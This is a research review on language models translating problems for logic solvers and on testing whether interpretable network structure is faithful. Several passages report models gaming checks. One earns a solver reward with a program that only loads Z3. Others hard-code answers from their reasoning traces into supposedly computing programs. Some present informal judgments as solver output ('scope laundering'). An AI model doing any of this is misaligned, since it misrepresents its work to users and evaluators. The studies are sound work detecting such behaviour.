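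Amonkar and colleagues found that larger problems did not give formalization the advantage its advocates expected. Advocates had thought solvers would pull ahead as problems grew, because the search grows much faster than the translation. The study compared the fifth of problems with the most constraints to the fifth with the fewest. In 10 of 12 combinations, Python's accuracy on the hardest group was less than half of its accuracy on the easiest. Direct solving also became less accurate.

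To find out why programs failed, the researchers read a small sample of faulty ones by Qwen3 and GPT-5. In Qwen3's programs, 95% of the semantic errors came from incorrectly stated constraints, such as an availability window that ended at 16:00 instead of 18:00. In the paper's introduction and conclusion, the researchers blame missing constraints, but they found few of those in their detailed analysis. Rewriting removed most crashes and most cases where the solver found no plan, but it could not help when the program ran and returned a wrong plan.

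These mistakes are hard to eliminate, even though they are simple to describe. They are also consistent with the break-even calculation, in which a low error rate per constraint leads to a high error rate per problem.

### The choice of formal language

Amonkar and colleagues found that ordinary Python beat Z3 in 15 of the 24 combinations, although Z3 is a specialized tool for this type of problem. They suggest that the models had seen much more Python in training. Most crashes in the Z3 programs involved incorrect use of Z3's functions.

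When He and Wang included an example in the prompt, Python scored higher than Prolog on ZebraLogic (71.7% to 58.8%) but lower on arithmetic with large numbers (72.6% to 78.0%).

Differences among logical languages can be even larger. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, compared Answer Set Programming with the rule engine Pyke and found accuracy gaps of up to 53.2 percentage points across settings that also varied how much supporting information the prompt contained. *Intermediate Languages Matter* (2025) tested four languages and ranked first-order logic highest, Answer Set Programming and the logic notation of the Python toolkit NLTK in between, and Pyke lowest.

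Language models also made mistakes specific to each solver's language. Answer Set Programming, for example, has two kinds of "not". The statement `-attending(ada)` means that Ada is definitely not attending, while `not attending(ada)` means only that the program cannot show that she is. If nobody has mentioned Ada's plans, only the second statement holds. English uses "not" for both, and the models often picked the wrong one.

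A system that loses to chain of thought may therefore be losing because of its formal language. This makes results like Amonkar's weaker evidence against solvers in general, and the early wins weaker evidence for them, since researchers could have tried several languages and reported the best. A designer should choose a language that the model writes well, even if another is more elegant for the problem.

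### Tests of 2026 models with and without tools

Recent experiments use a looser setup in which the model can write and run code repeatedly, and can use a solver, write its own search or reason in text. These tests measure the value of having tools, which is close to the performance claim but does not isolate the effect of solvers.

*HyperLogic* introduces 100 hard logic problems in Chinese and tests seven leading models from the summer of 2026 on them. The table shows average accuracy in percent over three runs. The "logic library" is a set of ready-made functions for stating a problem and passing it to a solver.

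| Model | Text only | With a code workspace | With the workspace and logic library |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7 | 40.3 | 45.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6 | 55.7 | 57.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0 | 41.3 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0 | 39.3 | 38.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3 | 26.0 | 20.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0 | 20.7 | 31.3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0 | 26.0 | 33.7 |

Running code raised every model's score by 17 to 40 points. Adding the logic library then helped five models and hurt two. Without the library, most programs contained no solver. For five of the models, 78% to 89% of the attempts with saved code used plain Python, typically a loop that listed candidate answers and filtered them by the rules. Most of the benefit therefore came from letting a computer do the search, and less came from dedicated solvers.

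The researchers designed these problems to be too large to solve in text, so the gains show what tools can do in favorable conditions. Every reference answer also came from a solver, so every problem in the test can be formalized. Even so, no model solved more than 57% of the problems correctly.

On a separate, easier set of problems from the same team, models answered in text and another model classified their mistakes. Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors involved missing a possibility or including one that the rules excluded, while 12% to 26% came from misreading a rule. This helps explain why code is useful. Today's models seem to understand the rules better than they can track the consequences, and a solver should help with the tracking.

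In *MathConstraint*, Pati, Li and colleagues (2026) report a similar experiment with twelve models and 329 mathematical puzzles, such as placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. When given tools, a model could run Python up to eight times and use Z3 and similar solvers. The table gives accuracy in percent for six of the models.

| Model | Text only | With Python and solvers |
|---|---|---|
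| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

The abstract gives an average gain of 28 points, which matches the average for the six proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The average over all twelve models is about 20. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gain, 52 points, but the researchers ran it without extended reasoning, so the tools partly replaced reasoning that the model could have done in text. GPT-5.5's gain of 14 points is better evidence of what a solver adds to strong reasoning.

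Pati and colleagues chose hard problems, as the HyperLogic team did, and kept only those that at least one leading model had failed. On an easier set of problems, GPT-5.5 gained only four points from tools, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost eleven.

When the researchers replayed the recorded runs and cut them off after four rounds instead of eight, some models lost up to 37 points. The models used the extra rounds to correct their programs and test different approaches. This freedom to experiment, which a single translation followed by error messages does not offer, may explain part of the advantage over older solver systems.

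### Better translators and larger problems

If translation is the weak point, developers can train models to translate. In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) trained a model on puzzles that a program had generated from logical formulas, so the correct formalization was known. The model received one reward for a right answer and another for a formula logically equivalent to the original. Z3 checked equivalence by searching for a case that satisfied one formula but not the other.

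A model with 9 billion parameters scored 97.2% on new puzzles of the same kind, compared with 83.5% after ordinary training with tools. Its score before training was 14.1%, mainly because it rarely gave an answer in a readable format. On unfamiliar puzzles, it scored 59.9%, compared with 47.9% after ordinary tool training. Claude Sonnet 5, a much larger commercial model, scored 72.5% on the unfamiliar puzzles.

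This is good evidence that training can reduce translation errors, but weaker evidence that solvers beat reasoning in text. The three leading models in the *HyperLogic* comparison scored between 97% and 98% with no tools on a sample from the same collection of logic puzzles. The solver let a small model match large ones, which mainly reduces cost. The training method also needs the correct formula for each problem, which a company's scheduling requests do not include.

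Sun and Meel's results also show that accuracy can overstate the quality of a translation. The trained model's formulas were equivalent to the originals in 94.0% of cases, but 97.2% of its answers were right. So at least half of the wrong formulas must have led to the right answer, which can easily happen with yes-or-no questions. When the researchers removed the reward for equivalence, accuracy fell to 91.2% and equivalence to 80.6%. In some cases the model received the reward for using a solver by running a program that only loaded Z3 and printed a message.

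Another reply is that researchers have tested problems that are too small. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on Blocksworld, a task of rearranging stacks of blocks, with up to 100 blocks. When reasoning in text, all three had fallen to 20% accuracy or lower by 30 blocks. When the models described the blocks in the planning language PDDL, Gemini 3 Flash scored 100% even at 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model without reasoning training, scored 30% at that size, but 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

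The planning program ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers counted a PDDL file as a successful plan if it matched the reference file. Those scores therefore show that a model can describe 100 blocks correctly, but not that the system would have delivered a plan within the time available.

However, Corrêa and colleagues found in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) that models could write valid plans for as many as 477 blocks without a planner. The collapse at 30 blocks may therefore reflect the particular models and prompts more than a limit on reasoning in text.

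Blocksworld is also unusually easy to translate, because each sentence of the description becomes one line of PDDL. This probably explains why performance fell so much less with problem size there than in Amonkar's scheduling problems. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this and tested descriptions in which a single sentence can stand for thousands of lines, such as one that puts every even-numbered block out of 10,000 into the same stack. Models often formalized such problems less accurately. Having the model write a short Python program that generates the PDDL worked better in nearly every domain.

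### Costs and guarantees

Formalization can save tokens even when it does not improve accuracy. The reasoning models that Amonkar and colleagues examined generally wrote fewer tokens when formalizing than when solving directly, except for Qwen3 on ZebraLogic, and formalizing in Python took fewer tokens than formalizing in Z3. *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning models often work out the answer in text before they write the program, which reduces the saving. Repeated runs and repairs also use tokens. In *MathConstraint*, tools lowered the cost per correct answer for some models, while others spent many rounds debugging.

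Advocates also argue that accuracy tables leave out the solver's guarantee. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) states that once the formal program is correct, the rest is deterministic solving. The value of this guarantee depends on the question. Anyone can check a proposed 13:30 meeting between James and John against their calendars, whichever method produced it. A quick check is not enough to confirm that no meeting time exists or that no cheaper schedule is possible, but a solver can prove such a claim for the constraints it received.

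Language models working in text are weak at recognizing that a problem has no solution. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized only 16.8% of the unsolvable MathConstraint puzzles as unsolvable. With tools, its accuracy at judging whether a solution existed rose from 72.0% to 91.8% across all puzzles. A Python loop can also establish that no solution exists, but only if it covers every case, which the user has to trust the model's code to do. Z3 covers the cases itself, which is a reason to prefer it for high-stakes questions even where Python has the higher average score.

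However, the guarantee covers only the formulas, and Qwen3's typical error was a misstated constraint. A user who needs the guarantee also has to check the translation, which is practical only if the formulas are short and clear enough to compare with the original problem.

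## Intervention tests of symbolic structure inside networks

Unlike a solver, whose answer can depend only on the program it receives, a neural network can reach its answer without using the symbols in its input or structure. Researchers therefore need intervention tests to find out whether the network relies on those symbols.

### What it takes to pass

Suppose a system flags a contract and gives "late delivery" as the only reason. Setting that concept to zero should remove the flag, and changing an unrelated concept should not. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this requirement. Let Δ̂ be the change in the output's score that the explanation predicts for an edit, and Δ the actual change. The explanation passes if |Δ − Δ̂| is no larger than a chosen tolerance. The paper adds that the edit must produce a kind of state that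 the network met in training, since a network may react to an input just because it is unfamiliar.

A test also needs a control that edits random concepts. If these edits change the answers as often as edits to the concepts named in the explanation, the named concepts have no special influence on the answers.

Passing does not rule out a reasoning shortcut, so researchers also compare the symbols' values with what people say the values should be.

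### Neural module networks

A neural module network turns a question into a small program whose steps are trained networks. "All the dogs are black" becomes:

```
equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))
```

The program is a tree in which `find`, at the bottom, locates the dogs, `filter` keeps the black ones, `count` counts each group, and `equal` compares the two numbers. Developers usually train the modules on final answers alone, so nothing makes `find[dogs]` find all the dogs, even though the program looks like an explanation of the answer.

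In *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020) checked what the modules did on two tasks. NLVR2 asks whether a sentence correctly describes a pair of images, and DROP asks questions about a passage of text. Annotators marked the correct output of each module for 536 NLVR2 examples and 215 DROP questions. The researchers supplied the correct programs during this check, so errors in the modules' outputs could not come from a badly chosen program.

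For images, each module assigns a probability to each candidate box. The researchers compared the boxes with probabilities above 0.5 to the annotators' hand-drawn boxes and computed an F1 score from 0 to 1. The candidate boxes don't line up perfectly with the annotators' boxes, so the highest possible score was 0.89.

The network with the most flexible `count` module was almost as accurate as LXMERT, the image-and-text model it was built on, but its modules scored only 0.11. In one example, `find[dogs]` missed a dog that was not black, because `find` was doing the filtering meant for `filter`. In another, `find` produced meaningless probabilities, but `count` still returned the correct number, three. The trained network was using reasoning shortcuts that its accuracy did not reveal.

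Subramanian and colleagues traced the problem to two features of the design. The first was the flexible `count` module, which had access to the image features and so could find objects itself. They replaced it with one that only adds up the probabilities from the module below, and then with one that also allows for overlapping boxes. The second was that a language model's encoding of a word includes its context. In "red car", the encoding of "car" also contains information about "red", so `find[car]` may look only for red cars. To prevent this, they blanked out the other words before encoding. They also trained `find` and `filter` in advance on labeled objects from a different dataset.

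| Network on NLVR2 | Accuracy | Module score (maximum 0.89) |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, no modules | 71.7% | None |
| `count` sees the image | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| `count` only adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| `count` also allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Overlap version, words encoded without context | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Overlap version, `find` and `filter` trained in advance | 69.6% | 0.36 |
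| Overlap version with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The module score more than quadrupled to 0.47, while accuracy fell by 2.5 percentage points. That score is still only about half the maximum, and the modules were much worse on rare objects. The best score for `find[dogs]` averaged 0.71, while the score for safety pins was 0.05.

In the DROP networks, each module spreads probability over the words of the passage. The score is the sum of −ln p over the correct phrases, where p is the probability the module assigns to each phrase, so lower is better. A module that assigns half its probability to the only correct phrase scores 0.69, and one that assigns it 1% scores 4.6.

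| Network on DROP | Answer F1 | Module score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without example programs, with a bypass | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| Trained without example programs, no bypass | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Trained with example programs | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| Trained with example programs and some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |

The `extract-answer` module bypasses the others by going straight from the passage to an answer. Removing it made the other modules more faithful but lowered answer F1 by 2.7 points. Supervising some of the module outputs did not lower F1. Simple rules generated the labels, which covered only the modules that pick out numbers and dates, yet the faithfulness score for `find` also improved, from 13.7 to 7.6 (lower is better). Example programs without these labels did not make the modules more faithful. The overall score in that case was 11.2, the worst in the table, so a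 network can learn to choose the right program without carrying out its steps.

### Corrupted knowledge graphs

Some systems that add a knowledge graph to a language model give each path through the graph an attention weight, which determines how much that path contributes to the graph's part of the calculation. They present the path with the highest weight as the reason for the answer.

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested two such systems, RN and MHGRN, on multiple-choice questions. They trained each system with the intact ConceptNet graph, froze it, and then changed every link in the graph. Take the link "child is located at classroom". The researchers tried five kinds of change:

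- **Swapping.** The link trades labels with another link chosen at random.
- **Replacing.** It gets the label that a separate scoring model considers least likely.
- **Rewiring.** It leads from "child" to some concept that was not a neighbor of "child".
- **Deleting.** It disappears, along with all but ten links in the graph.
- **A learned policy.** A program trained by trial and error chooses new labels that keep the system accurate while making the graph as implausible as possible.

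To measure how much meaning survived, they had a scoring model trained on the original graph estimate how likely each link was to be real, and took the average. Two structural measures compared how tightly each concept's neighbors link to each other and how many links each concept has. Both convert the distance d between the old and new graphs into 1/(1 + d), so identical graphs score 1. All the corrupted graphs scored below 0.16. (One of these figures is puzzling. By the published formula, swapping labels should leave the link-count score at or near 1, because no concept gains or loses a link, but the paper reports 0.006.)

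The table shows accuracy for MHGRN. The plausibility scores are for the graph used with CommonsenseQA.

| Graph at test time | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | Plausibility of links |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text model alone) | 53.4% | 62.0% | None |
| Original | 57.2% | 68.0% | 0.94 |
| Labels swapped | 53.4% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Labels replaced | 52.2% | 67.6% | 0.33 |
| Links rewired | 52.2% | 67.0% | 0.51 |
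| All but ten links deleted | 51.0% | 67.6% | 0.93 |
| Labels chosen by the policy | 55.5% | 67.7% | 0.31 |

On OpenBookQA, training with the graph raised accuracy by six points, but deleting almost the entire graph afterwards lowered it by only 0.4 points. When the researchers replaced the graph's contribution with zeros, accuracy was still 66.4%, so more than two-thirds of the gain remained. Paths through the graph therefore cannot explain most of the gain. Training with the graph may have improved the part of the system that reads text.

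On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, each of the simple changes eliminated the graph's benefit, so the system did rely on the graph. This fits Wang and colleagues' earlier finding that counting link types can account for such gains, since all these changes disturb the counts. The policy kept just over half of the benefit, even though most of its labels made no sense. Because it could search for labels that the trained system responded to well, its success shows that the system used the labels, but not that it used the meanings people give them.

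Raman and colleagues then asked three people to rate MHGRN's highest-weighted paths for 30 questions that the model had answered correctly. The raters scored each path from 0 to 1 on whether it made sense and on whether it was relevant to the question and answer.

| Paths from | Makes sense (CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA) | Relevant (CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA) |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 0.36, 0.36 | 0.08, 0.11 |
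| Graph corrupted by the policy | 0.35, 0.20 | 0.12, 0.10 |

One good path linked "print" to "handwritten" as an antonym, for a question about someone who wanted to send more personal cards. Most paths were much less helpful. The ratings are rough because the raters agreed only slightly (0.19 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) and the sample included paths to wrong answer choices. Still, people rated paths from the correct graph as no more relevant than paths from a nonsensical one.

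Attention weights accurately describe how the system averages its paths, but they leave out the text model's contribution and what the system does with the labels. The top-weighted path is therefore a poor explanation of the answer, and people did not find it convincing.

These systems used BERT. For current language models that read facts in the prompt, some evidence suggests that the right facts matter. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) kept the chain of facts leading to each answer and replaced all the surrounding facts with unrelated ones. Across four models and 125 questions, answer F1 changed by 0.003. It also barely changed on the 48 questions that the models could not answer without the supplied facts. However, the evidence that the models cited became slightly less faithful, so a model can answer correctly and still cite the wrong facts.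 *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removed parts of a graph from the prompt. Removing a path of three concepts was the most influential change in 57 of 128 medical examples, ahead of removing a single concept (41) or a link (30). Those figures compare the kinds of removal but do not measure how often the answers changed.

### A shortcut in database queries

*Beyond Accuracy* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) measured a shortcut in a task that turns English requests into database queries. For example, "Pull up url from safekeeping copy" should become `SELECT website FROM backup`. The names `website` and `backup` appear only in the schema, the database's list of tables and columns. The researchers trained two copies of a small language model on such requests, one with the schemas and one without.

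The copy that never saw a schema still got 93.5% of the names right on new requests, evidently by memorizing that "url" usually becomes "website". To expose this, Habibi and colleagues changed one word of the schema in each of 100 prompts and applied three rules:

1. The model's preference between the old and new word must shift by a set amount.
2. Copying the network's internal activation for the old word into the altered run, at a single layer, must restore at least 90% of the original preference.
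3. The same layer must work across examples.

The copy trained with schemas passed on 76% of the prompts, and the other copy passed on 59%. A 59% pass rate is high for a model that had learned to do without schemas. This may be partly because copying an activation in the earliest layers is almost the same as putting the old word back, which makes the second rule easy to satisfy. The first three layers accounted for 89% of the passes by the copy trained with schemas.

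A cruder intervention in the same paper, withholding the schema, shows a clearer difference between the two models. It lowered the share of correct names from 99.1% to 40.4% for the model trained with schemas but raised it from 83.6% to 93.5% for the other model.

### Classifiers with a layer of named concepts

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built text classifiers with a concept bottleneck layer as follows:

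1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews.
2. A second model scores how similar each training text is to each concept.
3. A correction step sets a concept's score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text.
4. The language model learns to predict these scores, with one neuron per concept.
5. A final layer multiplies each neuron's value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score for each class.

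Suppose a review has values of 2.0 for "overpriced" and 1.5 for "amazing flavors", with weights of −1 and +1 toward a positive rating. The total is −0.5, so the rating is negative. Setting "overpriced" to 0 changes the total to 1.5 and the rating to positive. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes a way to add a similar layer to a trained model, so that a bank could, for example, weaken the concept "politics" in credit decisions.

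The classifiers were about as accurate as RoBERTa, the ordinary language model that Sun and colleagues built them on.

| Test accuracy | Movie reviews | Yelp reviews | News topics | Encyclopedia topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoBERTa | 94.6% | 97.8% | 95.1% | 99.2% |
| With concepts | 94.1% | 98.1% | 94.5% | 99.3% |
| With concepts, no correction step | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.1% | 98.3% |

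The correction step closed most of the gap, but it used the correct answers. A positive review that complains about prices gets a zero for "overpriced". The neuron therefore learns something closer to "negative review that mentions high prices", and "overpriced" no longer describes it accurately.

When Sun and colleagues switched off the "overpriced" neuron on the Yelp test set, 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model judged that 2,162 of those reviews (79%) did say that something was overpriced, so the edit mostly affected relevant reviews. Measuring how selective it was would also require the share of all negative reviews that mention high prices and the result of switching off another neuron. The paper's "faithfulness" scores do not measure selectivity. They come from crowd workers who judged whether the concepts looked right, so they measure plausibility.

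### Information that leaks through concepts

A concept leaks when its value carries information that its name does not cover. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a network that stores the name of a basketball team in the value for "young", which helps it predict "male". Leakage does not lower accuracy, so it is easy to miss.

Correcting a model's concepts by hand can reveal leakage, where the concept values carry information beyond the concepts themselves. According to *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), a model that performs badly after such corrections always has leakage, but one that performs well may have it too. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a version of this test on images of robots, with concepts written by a language model. Replacing the detector's numerical output with the model's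 own answer for each concept left those answers unchanged, but accuracy fell by about as much as when the researchers supplied the true answers. The original numbers must therefore have carried extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead shuffles the concept labels among training images and retrains the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the images, so a model that stays accurate must be leaking information through the concept layer in some other way. One design that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly because its final layer used the class information in the exact values of the concepts. Sun's text classifier also combines automatic labels with exact values, so the same test would be worth running on it.

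### Models that write text

A few hundred concepts cannot cover everything needed to write a sentence, so for text generation Sun and colleagues placed unnamed neurons beside the named ones in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Information about the concepts can then pass through the unnamed neurons instead. To discourage this, they used adversarial training, in which a classifier is trained to predict the concepts from the unnamed neurons while those neurons are trained to make it fail.

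They then raised one concept's value, set the others to zero, and used a separate classifier to check whether the model wrote about that concept.

| Dataset | Steering success without adversarial training | With it | Perplexity with it | Perplexity of ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews | 57% | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News topics | 52% | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
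| Encyclopedia topics | 21% | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

The named neurons detected topics equally well with or without adversarial training. On the encyclopedia data, they picked the right topic more than 99% of the time in both cases, but without the training, turning up a topic produced text about that topic only 21% of the time. Only an intervention could have shown that the model made little use of the correct information in these neurons. Adversarial training improved control but made the text less predictable to another language model on three of the four datasets, although Sun and colleagues consider the differences too small to affect fluency.

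Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, built named concepts into a general-purpose model, Steerling-8B, from the start of its training. Just before choosing a token, a language model has a list of numbers, h. Steerling splits it into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

There are more than 33,000 named concepts and many more unnamed ones. Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts as h: named concepts, unnamed concepts and a residual. If a score of 5.0 consists of 2.0 from named concepts, 2.5 from unnamed ones and 0.5 from the residual, a reader can see reasons for only 2.0 of it.

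Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a module that "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts", but the module's equation does not enforce this. It defines the residual as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts always sum to h, whatever the concepts contain. Training discourages the model from using the residual, but the paper's measure of the concepts' contribution also counts the unnamed concepts.

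Madsen and colleagues trained models of many sizes with and without the concept module. The module lowered performance only slightly, and the drop did not grow with model size. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar-sized models that had used 2 to 16 times more computing power.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether editing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes in medical triage. The model recognized 47 of 132 dangerous cases written by a physician and missed the other 85. For each case, the researchers overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard.

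| Edit | Missed hazards corrected (of 85) | Correct detections lost (of 47) |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 | 25 |
| Hazard concepts set to high values from correctly detected cases | 19 | 24 |
| Random concepts set to zero | 26 | 29 |

Contrary to the prediction, turning the hazard concepts off had almost the same effect as turning them up, and editing random concepts as a control worked no worse. But the researchers generated the original answers with some randomness, and apparently the edited ones too, so many answers might have changed without any edit. The experiment shows that these edits were not useful for correcting the model, but it is weaker evidence about whether the concepts mean what their names suggest.

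### Which designs worked and what they cost

Supervising the intermediate symbols was the most reliable way to make the structure faithful. On DROP this did not reduce accuracy, but it required a source of labels. Restricting the information available to later parts of a network also worked, as with the simpler `count` modules, and so did blocking routes that bypassed the symbols. These changes lowered accuracy by up to about three points in the module networks and made text somewhat less predictable in Sun's generator.

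Closing every route for leakage is harder when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it always is for general text. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that some leakage is then useful because it keeps a model accurate, and that people can still edit the concepts as long as their edits do not erase the leaked information. Such a model may respond correctly to edits, but its listed concepts do not fully explain its answers.

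Faithful structure can also improve accuracy on unfamiliar problems. Subramanian and colleagues trained a DROP network on questions about maximums and "greater than", then tested it on minimums and "less than". Supervising the modules raised its F1 score from 32.3 to 78.3. They found no such benefit on the image task, where the network with the least faithful modules tended to generalize best.

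## Tests of whether generated programs explain the answer

A solver's derivation explains the system's answer only if the program means the same as the original problem and the solver, rather than the language model, finds the answer. In the puzzle about three talks, for example, a language model could solve the puzzle itself and write a program that only states the result.

### Models that solve the problem before writing the program

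In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar and colleagues examined the reasoning traces that models produce before writing a program. They used 100 problems from each of four datasets: calendar scheduling, meeting friends around a city, ZebraLogic and Blocksworld. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B formalized every problem twice, once in Python and once in a language that leaves the search to a solver (PDDL for Blocksworld, Z3 for the others). DeepSeek-V4-Flash formalized each problem once, bringing the total to 2,000 attempts. The study needed complete traces, which ruled out closed models such as Claude and GPT-5, whose developers release at most a summary.

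The researchers looked for "solver-like behavior", meaning text in the trace that assigns, tests or rules out values for the problem's unknowns. An example from a scheduling problem is "John is busy at 10:00, so that slot fails". Text that only plans the translation, such as "The program needs a variable for the start time", does not count.

Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, labeled every paragraph of every trace. A human annotator who could not see its labels agreed on 103 of 110 sampled paragraphs. Gemma also judged whether each program computed its answer or took it from the trace. A human checked 40 of these judgments and agreed with 38, but this check is weaker because the human saw Gemma's evidence first.

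Solver-like text appeared in 85% of traces and took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of traces it included a complete answer. The models did this even though the Python and Z3 prompts told them to let the program solve the problem.

Most programs then searched for the answer again instead of using this work. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) used something from the trace's answer. The table shows how each kind of program performed when the trace's answer was wrong.

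| What the program does | Programs | Correct when the trace's answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prints the trace's answer (hard-coded) | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Computes an answer, with some of the trace's decisions fixed in the code | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in a way chosen to arrive at the trace's answer | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

GPT-OSS wrote 40 of the 47 hard-coded programs, all in Python for the problems about meeting friends, so the overall rate is a poor guide to how often another model would hard-code on another task.

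Scoring only the output does not detect hard-coding, because a hard-coded program passes whenever the answer in the trace is right. All 26 hard-coded programs with a correct trace answer passed. If the right meeting time is 13:30, the program `print("13:30")` gets the same score as one that checks every slot against every calendar. The complete answers in the traces were right 87% to 98% of the time, depending on the model, so hard-coding would barely lower a benchmark score. But a user who opened the program to learn why the meeting is at 13:30 would not find the reason.

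Independent programs are better explanations because their search produces the printed answer, but they are not an independent check on the model. When the trace was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer. The model may have carried a single misreading of a constraint into both the trace and the program, or Gemma may have missed subtler copying.

Amonkar and colleagues added warnings to the prompt to prevent solver-like behavior, but these reduced it by only about a quarter. The warnings nearly eliminated GPT-OSS's hard-coded programs for the task of meeting friends, though some programs still followed an order of visits that the model had worked out in its trace.

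Hiding the values worked much better. The prompt uses placeholders, as in "Person1 is busy from T3 to T4", and the program receives the real names and times only when it runs. Solver-like text fell by 97%, from 2,820 tokens per problem to 78. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which could be chance. But Qwen's reasoning became 54% longer, partly because it had to plan for values that were not in the prompt.

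Hiding the values from the model guarantees that it cannot hard-code an answer, whereas reading the program can only suggest that it did not. The researchers tested this method with two models on the two scheduling datasets, where the values separate cleanly from the structure of the problem. It would be harder to apply to a contract, where the wording is itself the problem. A simple intervention test for a finished program is to change one busy period and run it again; if the answer is hard-coded, the program will still print 13:30.

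### A solver and a model that imitates one

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied a related failure, in which the model writes formulas and then gives a conclusion that does not follow from them. Their examples come from ContractNLI, a dataset of real non-disclosure agreements. Each pairs a contract passage (the premise, P) with a statement about it (the hypothesis, H), and the system must classify the statement as supported by the passage, contradicted by it or neither.

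The original labels reflect how people normally read contracts, so the researchers relabeled examples under strict logic. A passage entails a hypothesis if the passage cannot be true while the hypothesis is false. It contradicts the hypothesis if the two cannot both be true. Every other pair is neutral. For example, one passage limits the use of information to the purpose for which a party disclosed it, and the hypothesis limits its use to purposes stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept that the hypothesis follows, but the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure, so the strict label is neutral.

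The relabeling changed 109 labels, 89 of them to neutral. Many sensible legal inferences therefore depend on assumptions that the text leaves out. Even people found the boundary hard to draw, and the two annotators agreed on 81% of examples. The researchers also added edited hypotheses that supplied a missing assumption or removed the need for one, which brought the dataset to 610 examples.

They compared four conditions:

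- **Simple.** The model reads the labeling guidelines and chooses a label.
- **Structured.** The model receives the detailed instructions for formalization but gives only a label.
- **Model over formulas.** The model writes logical formulas and then gives the label that it says a solver would return.
- **Solver.** Z3 runs on the formalization and determines the label.

| Accuracy | Simple | Structured | Model over formulas | Solver |
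|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Reasoning over formulas beat simple classification for three of the five models, but using the solver beat it only for Claude. With the solver, DeepSeek and Llama scored below the 48% that a model would get by always choosing the most common label. The structured prompt lowered accuracy for every model, so the gains came from writing out the formulas rather than from the longer instructions.

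Broken code accounts for part of the solver's poor results. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs and 28.7% of Llama's were still unusable, but none of Claude's were. On its usable programs alone, DeepSeek would score about 59%, still below its 68.4% for simple classification.

(The Claude figures need some caution. The paper's breakdown of Claude's errors with the solver adds up to 12%, but an accuracy of 74.5% implies 25.5%. If the breakdown is right, the solver was more accurate than Claude's own reasoning over the formulas.)

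Wang and colleagues call the main failure "scope laundering". The model outputs an informal judgment of "entailment" or "contradiction" as if it were the result of formal reasoning, but running the solver gives "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding invalid inputs lowers Qwen's rate to 28.6%. A reader who sees formulas followed by a conclusion could not detect the failure without running the solver.

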